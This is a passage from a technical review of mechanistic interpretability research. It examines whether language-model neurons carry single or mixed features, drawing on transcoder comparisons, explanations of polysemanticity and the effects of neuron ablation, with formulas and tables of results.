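The other studies also don't compare the number of features in a layer with the number of neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* comes closest to showing a shortage of neurons, since a language has many more possible phrases than a model has neurons, but it doesn't establish how many of those phrases the model represents. The 1,500 facts about athletes' sports are few compared with the roughly 50,000 neurons in the five layers that Google DeepMind examined, although those neurons also do many other things. ROTATE treats each neuron separately, and a layer with more neurons than features could still contain output vectors that combine "mother" with "ride". Newgas's small networks shared neurons even when they had one available for every pair of inputs, so finding a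 mixed output vector doesn't by itself show that superposition caused it.

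## Evidence that many neurons work as single units

In 2025 and 2026, several groups found that a few hundred neurons can be enough to reproduce a simple behaviour, and that many of the units in trained transcoders are close copies of single neurons. If every feature were spread over a large share of a layer's neurons, reproducing the behaviour would take many more. These results are evidence against the view that neurons are the wrong units for analysis, but they don't show how many features an output vector carries.

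### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and should continue with "have" rather than "has". The researchers looked for a small set of neurons, called a circuit, that preserves the gap between the scores of the two verb forms.

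For each of four sentence patterns, they estimated every neuron's contribution from 300 training pairs, each made up of a sentence and a version with the subject's number changed. They kept the neurons with the largest contributions and replaced the activations of all the others with averages. With m as the average score gap on 40 new pairs, they calculated

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the full model − m with nothing intact)

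They also calculated the same ratio with the circuit ablated and everything else intact, which they call completeness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, came close to both values. The model has nearly 459,000 neurons.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than SAE features, and Arora and colleagues trace this to two choices. The first was to treat the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as the neurons, instead of the activations inside the layer, which made circuits about 100 times larger. The second was the method for estimating contributions. With integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps between the two versions of a sentence, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE feature circuits. Using RelP instead closed the gap. RelP takes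 the gradient of a copy of the model whose nonlinear steps are frozen so that they act linearly on the given input.

The researchers also traced how the chat version of the model answers questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The circuit for this question had 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the groups, this changed the model's top answer as expected. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, led the model to name the capitals of other states. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer.

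The researchers chose these groups and factors by hand for one question, so a test on all 50 questions in their dataset is more convincing. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of those questions.

None of these tests shows that the neurons' output vectors are unmixed. Suppose one neuron in the agreement circuit writes the sum of a "plural" feature and an unrelated "French" feature. The French part hardly affects the gap between "have" and "has", so the neuron would be included in the circuit with or without it. Ablation and rescaling also act on the whole output vector, so they don't test the two features separately.

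A neuron with several uses might still write only one feature. In an experiment on addition, Arora and colleagues found a neuron that contributed to the answer almost only when the sum ended in 7. Its automatically generated description mentions years such as 1797 and 2017 in texts about US presidents. These inputs are unrelated, but writing "the next digit is 7" would be useful in both cases.

### Keeping only the strongest activations

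*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* directly compares neurons with learned features. The researchers treated each neuron's activation as a feature and its output vector as that feature's direction, then ran standard SAE evaluations on them. In one version, they kept only the ten largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero. The table gives results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

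| Units | Score for automatic descriptions | Units with a recognisable pattern, out of 50 | Share of the output's variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 0.71 | 14 | 100% |
| Ten strongest neurons per token | 0.77 | 18 | 16% |
| SAE | 0.78 | 15 | 70% |
| Transcoder | 0.79 | 27 | 64% |

For the description score, a language model described the texts that activate a unit and then used the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The scores differ little between methods, but they are also close to the 0.68 scored by neurons in a model with random weights, which has learned nothing. One researcher judged the patterns without knowing which method each unit came from. The transcoder's lead came mostly from units for surface patterns, such as a particular word or punctuation mark.

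Keeping ten neurons per token brought the neurons' score almost level with the SAE's, but those ten account for only 16 percent of the variance in the layer's output. The activations that are easiest to describe are therefore a small part of that output. Interpretable units were also hard to edit with. All the methods failed almost every time on a test of changing one attribute of an entity, such as a country's capital.

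### Transcoder units that copy a neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski approached the question from the other side, by asking how many of the units in a trained transcoder are copies of neurons. A transcoder unit has one vector of reading weights, while a gated neuron has two, so they first had to work out which direction a neuron reads. When the gate is wide open, σ(g) is close to g and the activation is roughly g × u. Its gradient with respect to the stream is then

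u × w_gate + g × w_in

If g and u are about equally large, this points along w_in + w_gate when the activation is positive and along w_in − w_gate when it is negative. At strong activations, a neuron therefore has a single reading direction for each sign of its activation. This approximation fails at weaker activations.

They call a transcoder unit a neuron feature if its reading weights and output direction both have a cosine similarity above a cutoff with those of the same neuron. The cutoff is 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. In most of the 13 transcoders they examined, neuron features formed a distinct cluster. The table shows how common neuron features were two-thirds of the way through four Gemma 3 models, using the 0.6 cutoff.

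| Model | Share of transcoder units that match a neuron | Share of activity from those units |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

All four transcoders have about 262,000 units, so part of the rise in the middle column comes from the larger models having more neurons. The share of activity is much higher because matching units fire more than ten times as often as the others.

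The share of activity that matching units produced varies between transcoders. With the stricter cutoff of 0.7, the share averaged over the second half of each model's layers was 51 to 59 percent in seven of the 13 transcoders, 43 to 48 percent in two, and 14 to 35 percent in the other four.

Ye and colleagues had reported much less agreement. Only 3.2 percent of the units in their transcoder had an output direction whose cosine with some neuron's output vector was above 0.9. Those units could still account for a large share of the activity, because they counted every unit equally however often it fired. But they also found such a match for only 5.7 percent of neurons, whereas Shabalin and Piotrowski found one for 56 percent of neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B, even though their transcoder had only 32,000 units. The two teams used different models, layers and transcoders, and it isn't clear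 which difference matters most.

### Stability and faithfulness

A transcoder unit that reflects something in the model should reappear if researchers retrain the transcoder from a different random start. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. In a transcoder with about 256,000 units, 20,400 had a close counterpart in the other run, and 12,600 of those matched a neuron. Of all the units that matched a neuron, nearly nine in ten reappeared. But with a different training method, 67,000 units reappeared and only 13,000 matched a neuron, so most of the stable units there must represent something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what these units represent.

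They also compared how the MLP layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input. The Jacobian is the matrix of how much each output coordinate changes for a tiny change in each input coordinate. The cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was only about 0.3. The units that matched neurons reached 0.3 by themselves, while all the others together reached about 0.05. So the matching units account for most of the similarity by this measure, although the similarity is low. We can infer little from this comparison about the effects of larger changes, such as ablating a neuron.

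A case study of addition tested larger changes. Feucht and colleagues had earlier found that removing 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B cut accuracy on addition from about 94 percent to 24 percent. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder units that write to the same part of the residual stream, and removing their contributions cut accuracy to 31 percent. Removing only the 63 units that most closely match the neurons' output vectors left accuracy at 75 percent. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and they consider these units artifacts of training. But removing both groups lowered accuracy much further than removing the 63 alone, which suggests that the 24 matter at least as a backup.

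A small number of neurons can also approximate a whole layer if their output is corrected. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons on each token, the model's predictions were worse than with a transcoder. After they trained a linear map W to correct the pruned output, the predictions were closer to the original model's than those made with the transcoder, although the transcoder still reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. This is good evidence that the strongest activations contain most of the information needed for the model's predictions. It is weaker evidence about the original output vectors, because the correction replaces every vector v with Wv.

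### Weaker activations, early layers and phrases

Neurons look much less like single units outside their strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed an AI judge ten excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, and asked which unit a new excerpt belonged to. When the excerpts came from the strongest activations, the judge did about as well with neurons as with transcoder units. When they came from the whole range of activations, its accuracy fell noticeably more for neurons than for transcoder units. The transcoder units that match neurons avoid some of this problem by firing only about a third as often as the neurons.

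The share of units that match a neuron also depends on the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced which transcoder units influenced particular predictions. In every transcoder they traced, at least 38 percent of the influential units in the last third of the layers matched a neuron, compared with at most 33 percent in the first third. The share in the first third usually fell when they kept only the most influential units. They suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would fit the neurons shared among phrases in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. However, they also found that the number of matches in early layers depends on how the transcoder is trained.

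The contrast between neurons and transcoder units was clearest for phrases. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "public health", the researchers chose the best single unit of each kind from the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. They then checked whether the text that activated the unit most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6 percent of phrases with transcoder units and for none with neurons. But a classifier that used eight neurons could distinguish the phrase from near misses (texts with only one of the two words) almost perfectly. The information was spread over several neurons that each also responded to other things, much as in the six-feature example.

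This doesn't prove that the model treats each phrase as a feature. How many phrases a transcoder's units matched also depended on its training. In Qwen 3 4B, one transcoder's units matched 21.7 percent of the phrases and another's matched only 2.6 percent, although classifiers did about equally well with both.

Without any transcoder, the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B-A4B did better than the ordinary models. Among the neurons in its routed experts (its small MLPs), the best neuron's top text contained the phrase 20.1 percent of the time. This is consistent with the idea that having more neurons reduces sharing. But a routed neuron can fire only on tokens sent to its expert, which narrows its top examples even if its weights are no more specialised. The result also concerns only what activates the neurons, so it doesn't show whether their output vectors are less mixed.

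### A layer with too few neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski created a real shortage of neurons by training progressively narrower MLP layers (students) to imitate a layer of Gemma 3 4B (the teacher). A student with as many neurons as the teacher reproduced 72.6 percent of the teacher's 10,240 neurons closely enough to count as matches. That share fell to 28.2, 6.3 and 0.9 percent as they halved the student's width three times. The output error rose only from 2.3 to 15.2 percent of the variance, so the narrow students reproduced much of the teacher's output without copying most of its neurons.

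To look for neurons that a student represented without having a copy of them, the researchers divided tokens into those on which a given teacher neuron was among the 32 strongest and all the others. They measured, in standard deviations, how far apart the layer's outputs for the two sets were along that neuron's output vector. They counted the neuron as represented if the student preserved at least 70 percent of this separation. In the student with 2,560 neurons, this was true of about 7 percent of the teacher's neurons that had no match in the weights, compared with 9 percent that did have one.

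Teacher neuron 4300, for example, fires on brackets that open asides. The student had no close copy of it, but student neurons for dashes, commas and digits together pushed the output in the right direction. The dash neuron alone contributed more than enough, because most of the tokens it fired hardest on also activated neuron 4300.

This is useful evidence that a shortage of neurons can lead a realistic layer to share them. However, the students' solution relies partly on features that occur together, while the argument from sparsity concerns features that rarely do. The measure also isn't very discriminating. Student activations predicted 62 percent of the variance of a typical neuron represented without a copy, and 53 percent for comparable neurons that had failed the test.

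### What a match says about an output vector

A transcoder unit and a neuron can match on both sides while the neuron's output vector carries several features. If the cosine similarity between an output vector v and a unit's direction f is c, then f accounts for a share c² of v's squared length:

v / |v| = c f + √(1 − c²) r

where f and r have length 1 and are at right angles. At the cutoff of 0.7, f accounts for just 49 percent. Even at 0.9, it leaves 19 percent for r, which could contain another feature.

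A perfect match would still not show that f is one feature, because a transcoder, like an SAE, can store a neuron's whole mixture as a single unit. A case from Gemma 3 4B shows that matching units can be polysemantic. Neuron 5039 in layer 22 fires on "red" and on "transparent", as well as on words like "display" and "visibility". One transcoder has a unit that matches this neuron and responds to both "red" and "transparent". In another transcoder, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a unit that responds only to "red". Its output direction is roughly

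0.68 × (neuron 5039) + 0.38 × (neuron 7405) + 0.15 × (neuron 10100) + 0.09 × (neuron 4137)

where neuron 7405 responds to colour words in general. The sum has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the unit's direction, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. On the output side, this unit would pass the 0.7 cutoff as a match for neuron 5039, even though a combination of neurons describes it better. Only its reading weights keep it from counting as a copy of the neuron.

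A match shows that the neuron's contribution is distinctive enough for a transcoder to reproduce it as a unit. If the match also recurs across training runs, it is unlikely to be an accident of one transcoder. It is therefore reasonable to name, trace or ablate the neuron as a whole. Its output vector can still contain several features, because selectivity at strong activations concerns only when the neuron fires.

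The lack of a match is even less informative. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder on a layer of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, which has 131,584 neurons. A transcoder of the usual size could give each neuron two units, one for each sign, but theirs matched only 25.6 percent of the neurons. When they started training from the neurons' own reading directions, it matched 44 percent. So many neurons go unmatched because of how the transcoder is trained, regardless of what their output vectors contain. A more direct test would be to split the output vectors of matched and unmatched neurons with a method such as ROTATE, by Avrahamy and colleagues, and check whether the parts have separate effects on the model's predictions.

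## Other explanations for neurons that carry several features

Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemanticity, although researchers often treat polysemanticity as proof of it. Polysemanticity is an observation about how one neuron responds, while superposition is a claim about the whole network. In a language model, the directions that represent features might not line up with individual neurons, training might leave two features on one neuron by chance, or a neuron might respond to a word with two meanings. Researchers might also be wrong that a neuron carries several features.

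### Features at an angle to the neurons

If the feature "red" activates only neuron 1 and "round" activates only neuron 2, each neuron has one function. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees can make red produce the activations (0.71, −0.71) and round produce (0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, but the two directions are still perpendicular, so a later layer can read each feature without interference. Shi and colleagues use a rotation like this to show that polysemantic neurons don't require superposition. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022) likewise distinguishes polysemanticity caused by overlapping feature directions from polysemanticity caused by perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons.

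The rotation also mixes the output vectors. Suppose the layer has to write red along a direction r in the residual stream and round along a direction s. With the activations above, the neurons' output vectors must be

v₁ = 0.71 (r + s) and v₂ = 0.71 (r − s)

Each vector carries both features, although there are as many neurons as features.

The usual reply is that this arrangement can lose information because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Before a ReLU, neuron 1 receives 0.71 × (red + round) and neuron 2 receives 0.71 × (red − round). Whenever round is stronger than red, the ReLU sets neuron 2 to zero, leaving only the sum of the features. An input with round at 1 and no red then looks the same as an input with both at 0.5. Features that line up with the neurons would pass through intact. Researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that the network's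 operations make its axes special.

This makes features more likely to line up with neurons during training, but doesn't guarantee it. The effect is also weaker for gated neurons, whose activations can be negative. While the gates stay open at a steady level, the layer is close to linear, and rotating the features away from the neurons barely raises the loss.

The reply also applies only to activations inside the MLP layer. An output vector lies in the residual stream, which, as Barez and colleagues note, has no privileged basis. An output vector with 4,096 nonzero entries may be a single feature's direction, because a suitable rotation of the stream would turn it into (1, 0, 0, …). Rotation neither creates nor removes mixtures of features, because it turns the output vector and the feature directions together, leaving the angles between them unchanged.

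The nonlinear function also doesn't directly favour unmixed output vectors, because it acts before the activation multiplies the output vector. A neuron that fires only for red could write r + s without any penalty from the ReLU. Whether the extra s does any harm depends on the later layers that read it and on what the other neurons write.

### Sharing left over from training

Two features can also end up on the same neuron because of the network's initial weights. Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), call this incidental polysemanticity and show that it can arise even when the network has ample neurons. An earlier research post, *Incidental polysemanticity* (2023), explains the mechanism in a small network much like the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. The network rebuilds its input from the activations of a hidden layer, and each input contains exactly one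 feature. The training loss includes a penalty on the total size of the activations.

Let w be the list of weights that connect one feature to the neurons. Leaving out constant factors and the effect of other features, training changes the size of a positive weight wₖ at the rate

(1 − |w|²) wₖ − λ

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The upward push is proportional to the weight, while the downward push is the same for every weight. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink. As |w|² approaches 1, the upward push weakens and more weights start to shrink, until only one is left. The neuron that happened to have the largest weight at the start usually wins the feature.

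Sometimes the same neuron is in the lead for two features. If both weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and training pushes at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, each feature adds a negative amount to the other's output, the output ReLU removes it, and both features stay. With n features and m neurons, any two features start out on the same neuron with probability 1/m, and half of these collisions have opposite signs. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore about

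n² / 4m

For 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, that is about 25. Sharing becomes unlikely only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features. The experiments in the post matched this prediction fairly well.

A shared neuron in this network has a mixed output vector that promotes one feature when its activation is positive and the other when it is negative. Gated neurons in language models can do the same, and neuron 9005 in Gemma appears to. But language models aren't usually trained with this penalty on activations, and the researchers acknowledge that the penalty isn't the main reason neurons are special in modern networks. They chose it because it makes the effect easy to study.

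A reader of the post objected that the two features never occur together in the training data, so sharing a neuron does no harm. If they did, their contributions would cancel and the network would lose both. The reader expected much less sharing, and perhaps none, once features occurred together often enough. The researchers replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but they hadn't tested how much the frequency matters.

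Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons during training can also lead to incidental polysemanticity. Bereska and Gavves, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), describe a related hypothesis about dropout, a training method that switches off neurons at random. A network can protect a feature from dropout by storing copies of it on several neurons, but the copies take up space. If 50 features each need four neurons and the layer has 100, the average neuron has to carry two features, even though there are twice as many neurons as features.

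Adler, Alistarh and Shavit offer a more general reason in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. They trained a network with 16 neurons to decide whether at least one of eight pairs of inputs was fully present. The network encoded the pairs with overlapping sets of neurons, even though it could have given each pair its own neuron and had eight left over. One pair used neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, another used 0, 6, 8 and 14, and neuron 4 was used for four pairs.

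The researchers suggest that training finds overlapping codes because they far outnumber codes that give each pair its own neuron. With eight pairs and 16 neurons, there are about 500 million ways to give each pair its own neuron, but about 10²⁶ ways to give each pair any four neurons. Many of the four-neuron assignments wouldn't work, and having many solutions doesn't guarantee that training will reach one, so the researchers present this as a hypothesis that still needs evidence or a proof.

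Their example is better evidence about polysemantic neurons than about mixed output vectors. The network has a single output, so every neuron writes along the same line, and neuron 4 adds evidence for "yes" whichever of its four pairs is present. Sharing a neuron does little harm here because the output doesn't have to show which pair is present. Newgas's networks also had enough neurons, but they needed a separate output for every pair, which makes them the stronger example of mixed output vectors without a shortage of neurons.

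### Words with several meanings

A neuron that fires in sentences about loans and in sentences about rivers looks polysemantic, but it may simply respond to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested how often this happens. They took 407 words with at least two distinct meanings and compared the activations of MLP neurons on pairs of sentences, at the position of the chosen word:

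| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (money) twice | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| **Different word** | Two synonyms | Two unrelated words |

In all nine models they tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for synonyms. To measure the size of the effect, they calculated

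R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − both different)

where each term is the average similarity for that kind of pair. If the effects of word and meaning simply add up, as they roughly did, the word accounts for a share (1 + R)/2 of the extra similarity. R fell from 0.74 in GPT-2's first layer to 0.29 in its last, so the word's share fell from about 87 to 65 percent. In Llama 2 70B, R averaged 0.45, a share of about 72 percent.

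These shares don't measure how much polysemanticity comes from shared words. Superposition should cause overlap between unrelated words with unrelated meanings, and the formula subtracts that overlap as its baseline. A correction for neurons that detect word forms reclassified only 6.5 percent of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in one layer of GPT-2, and 10.4 percent on average across layers. Ait Hou and Hwa consider these figures lower bounds because the correction covered only the 50 strongest detectors for each word.

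They also tested whether neurons that distinguish a word's meanings (sense-selective neurons) affect the model differently from those that don't (sense-blind neurons). For 53 words in GPT-2, they replaced the activations of 142 neurons at a time with averages and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts text worse. Specificity is the difference between the perplexity changes for the word's two meanings.

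| Neurons ablated | Specificity | Change for meaning A | Change for meaning B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective for A | 0.66 | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for B | 2.52 | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | 0.24 | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | 0.32 | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Ablating sense-selective neurons was 6.6 times as specific as ablating sense-blind ones, if we average the two selective groups. Most of that difference comes from meaning B. The result for meaning A could be noise, because ablating random neurons changed perplexity more than ablating the selective ones did, though in the opposite direction.

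Leaving sense-blind neurons alone made knowledge edits only slightly more selective. Ait Hou and Hwa tested this with ROME, which changes a model's output about a subject by editing the output weights of an MLP layer. They changed the model's prediction for one meaning of a word and checked whether the other meaning stayed intact. The selectivity score was 0.519 for ordinary edits and 0.540 for edits that left sense-blind neurons alone. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), but it is probably too small to fix an imprecise edit.

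"Sense-blind" is also a broad category. A neuron counts as sense-blind if it responds about equally to a word's two meanings, so a neuron that tracks something unrelated to the word would also count. The same problem affects the researchers' most striking example, an SAE feature that didn't distinguish the meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". They interpret it as encoding word form, but those words have no form in common, and the feature fires on nearly half of all inputs.

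The study measured when these neurons activate, so it doesn't show what they write. A neuron that fires on "bank" might write a single feature, "the word is bank", and later layers would then determine the meaning. It might also write "loan" and "shore" together, in which case its output vector would be mixed for a reason other than a shortage of neurons. Shared words can't explain some cases, such as Gemma's neuron 6528, which combines "mother" with words about riding.

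### Patterns that observers find anywhere

People usually find a pattern in a neuron's top examples, but they find one about as often in the top examples for a random direction. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 neurons in BERT, an early language model. They did the same for 33 random directions and added 29 sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators, who didn't know whether a set was random, both found a pattern for 80 percent of the neurons, 82 percent of the random directions and 14 percent of the random sets.

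The patterns changed with the source of the text. Neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs when the sentences came from Quora. Its top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events with dates, and those from novels described people taking out documents and business cards. Across four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. A neuron that appears to have a single clear function in one dataset could therefore look polysemantic across all four.

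BERT's geometry explains much of this. The model represents similar sentences by nearby vectors, so the sentences farthest along any direction often come from the same cluster and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster farthest along a given direction differs between datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues found some directions along which a word became steadily more or less frequent, but some of these trends held in only one dataset.

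However, they used "neurons" to mean the 768 coordinates of BERT's final hidden state, not the units inside an MLP layer. Those coordinates belong to the residual stream, where there is little reason to expect them to be easier to interpret than random directions. The result is a strong reason to be cautious about top examples, but it doesn't show that MLP neurons are no better than random directions. Geva and colleagues' test with random vectors showed that lists of an output vector's top tokens carry a similar risk.

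Observers can also miss a single feature because they have no name for it. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that people may or may not be able to describe. They call a neuron polysemantic only if it activates strongly for two concepts and changing its activation affects the model's behaviour on both, so unrelated top examples aren't enough. Meeting this definition still doesn't show that the neuron's output vector is mixed, because one output feature could be useful in both cases, as with the Llama neuron for sums and years ending in 7.

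### How to tell the causes apart

Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. Bereska and Gavves adopt superposition as a working hypothesis, which is reasonable given how many features a language model seems to need. But any one or more of these causes could explain a particular mixed output vector.

One useful experiment would be to train models on the same data with different numbers of neurons per layer and decompose their output vectors by the same method. The explanations predict different results:

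| Cause | Effect of adding neurons | Another test |
|---|---|---|
| Too few neurons | Mixing falls, and stops once there are enough neurons for the features the layer writes | Making features rarer should increase mixing |
| Features at an angle | No clear reason for mixing to fall | One rotation of the activations should give every feature its own axis |
| Chance in training | Mixing falls but continues well after there are enough neurons | A new random start should change which features share a neuron |
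| Words with several meanings | Little change | The apparent mixing should disappear when the test texts have no words in common |
| Misreading | Little change | Random vectors should appear just as mixed |

Suppose a layer has 14,336 neurons, as in Llama 3.1 8B, and writes 10,000 features. It has more neurons than features, so a shortage of neurons wouldn't cause any mixing. The formula for incidental sharing still predicts about 1,700 shared neurons, or 12 percent of the layer. Doubling the number of neurons would reduce that to about 900, or 3 percent of the larger layer. These figures come from a toy model, but they show that a layer with spare neurons could have some mixing even if most of its neurons aren't shared.

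A serious complication for the experiment is that a model with more neurons may use them to represent more features, as Guo and colleagues' toy networks did when they had more dimensions. Mixing could then persist because the shortage persisted, even though the data hadn't changed. Shabalin and Piotrowski avoided much of this problem by training narrow layers to imitate one fixed layer of Gemma 3 4B. Researchers could do the same with layers wider than the original, then check whether the output vectors split into simpler ones. Mixture-of-experts models are a natural comparison, but the existing result on phrases covers what activates their neurons, not what those neurons output.

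Kong and colleagues tried something similar in smaller networks. As Shi and colleagues describe it, they split each neuron into several with fewer connections, keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. On logical tasks, this made the neurons less polysemantic and improved accuracy, with the largest gains where neurons had served the most features. Splitting the connections at random worked nearly as well. The experiment suggests that sharing neurons lowers accuracy, but it doesn't show why the sharing arose, since extra neurons could help whether the cause was a shortage of neurons or chance.

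*Incidental polysemanticity* proposes a way to separate features that share a neuron, which could also test whether a shortage of neurons caused the sharing. Researchers would copy the neuron, halve both copies' output vectors so that the layer's output stayed the same, add a little noise to the reading weights and continue training. If each copy took over a different feature and the loss hardly changed, a shortage would be an unlikely explanation. If the loss clearly dropped, sharing had been raising it, which fits a shortage better. If the copies stayed alike, the result would be ambiguous, because the neuron might have only one function, or sharing might do too little harm for training to separate the features. The post doesn't report any trial of this procedure.

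## What ablating a neuron removes

When a neuron's output vector carries several features, ablating the neuron removes all of them together. Researchers ablate a neuron by replacing its activation with another number as the model runs, without changing the weights. The replacement is usually zero, the neuron's average activation, or its activation on unrelated text (resample ablation).

### What leaves the residual stream

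A neuron with activation a and output vector v adds av to the residual stream. If researchers replace a with b, the stream just after the layer changes from x to

x′ = x − (a − b)v

A neuron with activation a and output vector v adds av to the residual stream. Ablation replaces a with a fixed value b, which is zero in zero ablation and the neuron's average activation in mean ablation. This subtracts (a − b)v from the stream. If v = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are feature directions, ablation removes (a − b)c₁ of the first feature and (a − b)c₂ of the second. The choice of b changes both amounts but not their ratio.

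Suppose a neuron's output vector is 0.5 times a "French" direction plus 1 times a "date" direction, and its activation is 4. Zero ablation removes 2 units of French and 4 units of date. If other neurons supply 6 units of French and no date, French drops from 8 to 6 while date drops from 4 to 0. Ablating this neuron removes French and date in a fixed 1-to-2 ratio, but how much of each feature remains depends on the rest of the model.

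Mean ablation also changes the stream on texts where the neuron was inactive. If the neuron's average activation is 1, mean ablation adds 0.5 units of French and 1 unit of date to every such text. This hardly matters for a neuron that rarely fires, because its average is close to zero.

Zero isn't always a neutral value either. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons that help chat models to judge whether a statement is true. They put every ablation on a single scale:

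λ = 2(m − b) / (a′ − a)

Here a is the neuron's activation on a statement, a′ is its activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and m is the midpoint of the two. A dose λ of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it to m, which removes the difference between true and false, and −1 replaces a with a′.

If a neuron has activation 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart, zero ablation gives the true statement a dose of 2(2 − 0)/(1 − 3) = −2, so the neuron now signals "false" more strongly than it does on the false statement. For the false statement the dose is +2, which strengthens the signal that the ablation was meant to remove. Setting the activation to 2 would remove the difference in both cases.

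### Normalization and later layers

If a later layer reads the stream along a vector r, zero ablation changes its reading by −a(r · v), provided that nothing in between responds to the change. In a real model, normalization and later neurons do respond, so this is only a first-order estimate.

Normalization divides the stream by a scale S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Ablation usually shortens the stream, so the scale falls to some smaller S′ and everything left in the stream grows. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out what this does to the score of the correct next token:

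change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × direct change

The direct change is the change in score that the ablation would cause if the scale stayed at S. If the original score is 10, the direct change is −0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, then the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2 percent difference in scale offsets more than a third of the direct change. If the ratio were 1.06, the score would change by +0.07, and the ablation would seem to help.

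Rushing and Nanda measured this for attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects, zero ablation lowered the scale every time, and resample ablation lowered it on 91 percent of them. One neuron usually adds much less to the stream than a head does, so its effect on the scale should be smaller, but ablating hundreds of neurons at once could have a large effect. Rushing and Nanda suggest either holding the scale fixed or avoiding zero ablation. In Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, which also normalize the MLP layer's output, ablating one neuron rescales what all the others in its layer contribute.

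Ablating a neuron affects later neurons unevenly. If a later ReLU neuron has an input of 0.5 and the ablation lowers that input by 4, its activation falls by only 0.5. If its input was already negative, lowering it further doesn't change its activation.

### One neuron out of four

The layer with six features and four shared neurons shows what this means for a mixed output vector. Each neuron there writes the three features that have its letter in their names, and a later step subtracts 1 from every score and applies ReLU. With neuron A set to zero, the layer gives these results:

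| Present | Scores for AB, AC, AD, BC, BD, CD | Left after the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | Nothing |
| BC | 1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 1 | BC |
| AB and AC | 1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 1 | BC |

Ablating A, one of the four neurons, destroys AB, AC and AD, which are half of the features. BC, BD and CD remain intact when they occur alone, since A doesn't fire for them.

In the bottom row, ablating neuron A causes less obvious damage. When AB and AC are both present, B and C still fire, just as they do for BC. Later layers therefore receive BC, which isn't in the input and which A never writes. The intact layer also gave a false reading of BC, but it was weaker than the true readings of AB and AC.

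The result of mean ablation depends on how common the features are. If each is present on 1 percent of inputs, A's average activation is 0.03, and mean ablation is almost the same as zero ablation. If each is present on 20 percent, the average is 0.6. AB survives at a strength of 0.6 when it occurs alone, but BC alone produces false readings of AB and AC at the same strength.

### What damage does and doesn't prove

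An experimenter who ablated A and tested this layer only on inputs with AB would see the feature vanish and might call A "the AB neuron", but would have called it "the AC neuron" after testing AC instead. Damage to a behaviour shows that the neuron contributed to it, but not that the neuron is dedicated to it.

A neuron can also contribute to a feature even if ablating it does no damage. Suppose three neurons each add 1 to a feature's score, and a later layer's output depends only on whether the total is above 1.5. Ablating any one neuron leaves a total of 2, so the output doesn't change, but ablating any two leaves a total of 1, which is too low for the later layer to register the feature. Ablating the neurons only one at a time would make it seem that none of them matters, although together they supply the whole feature.

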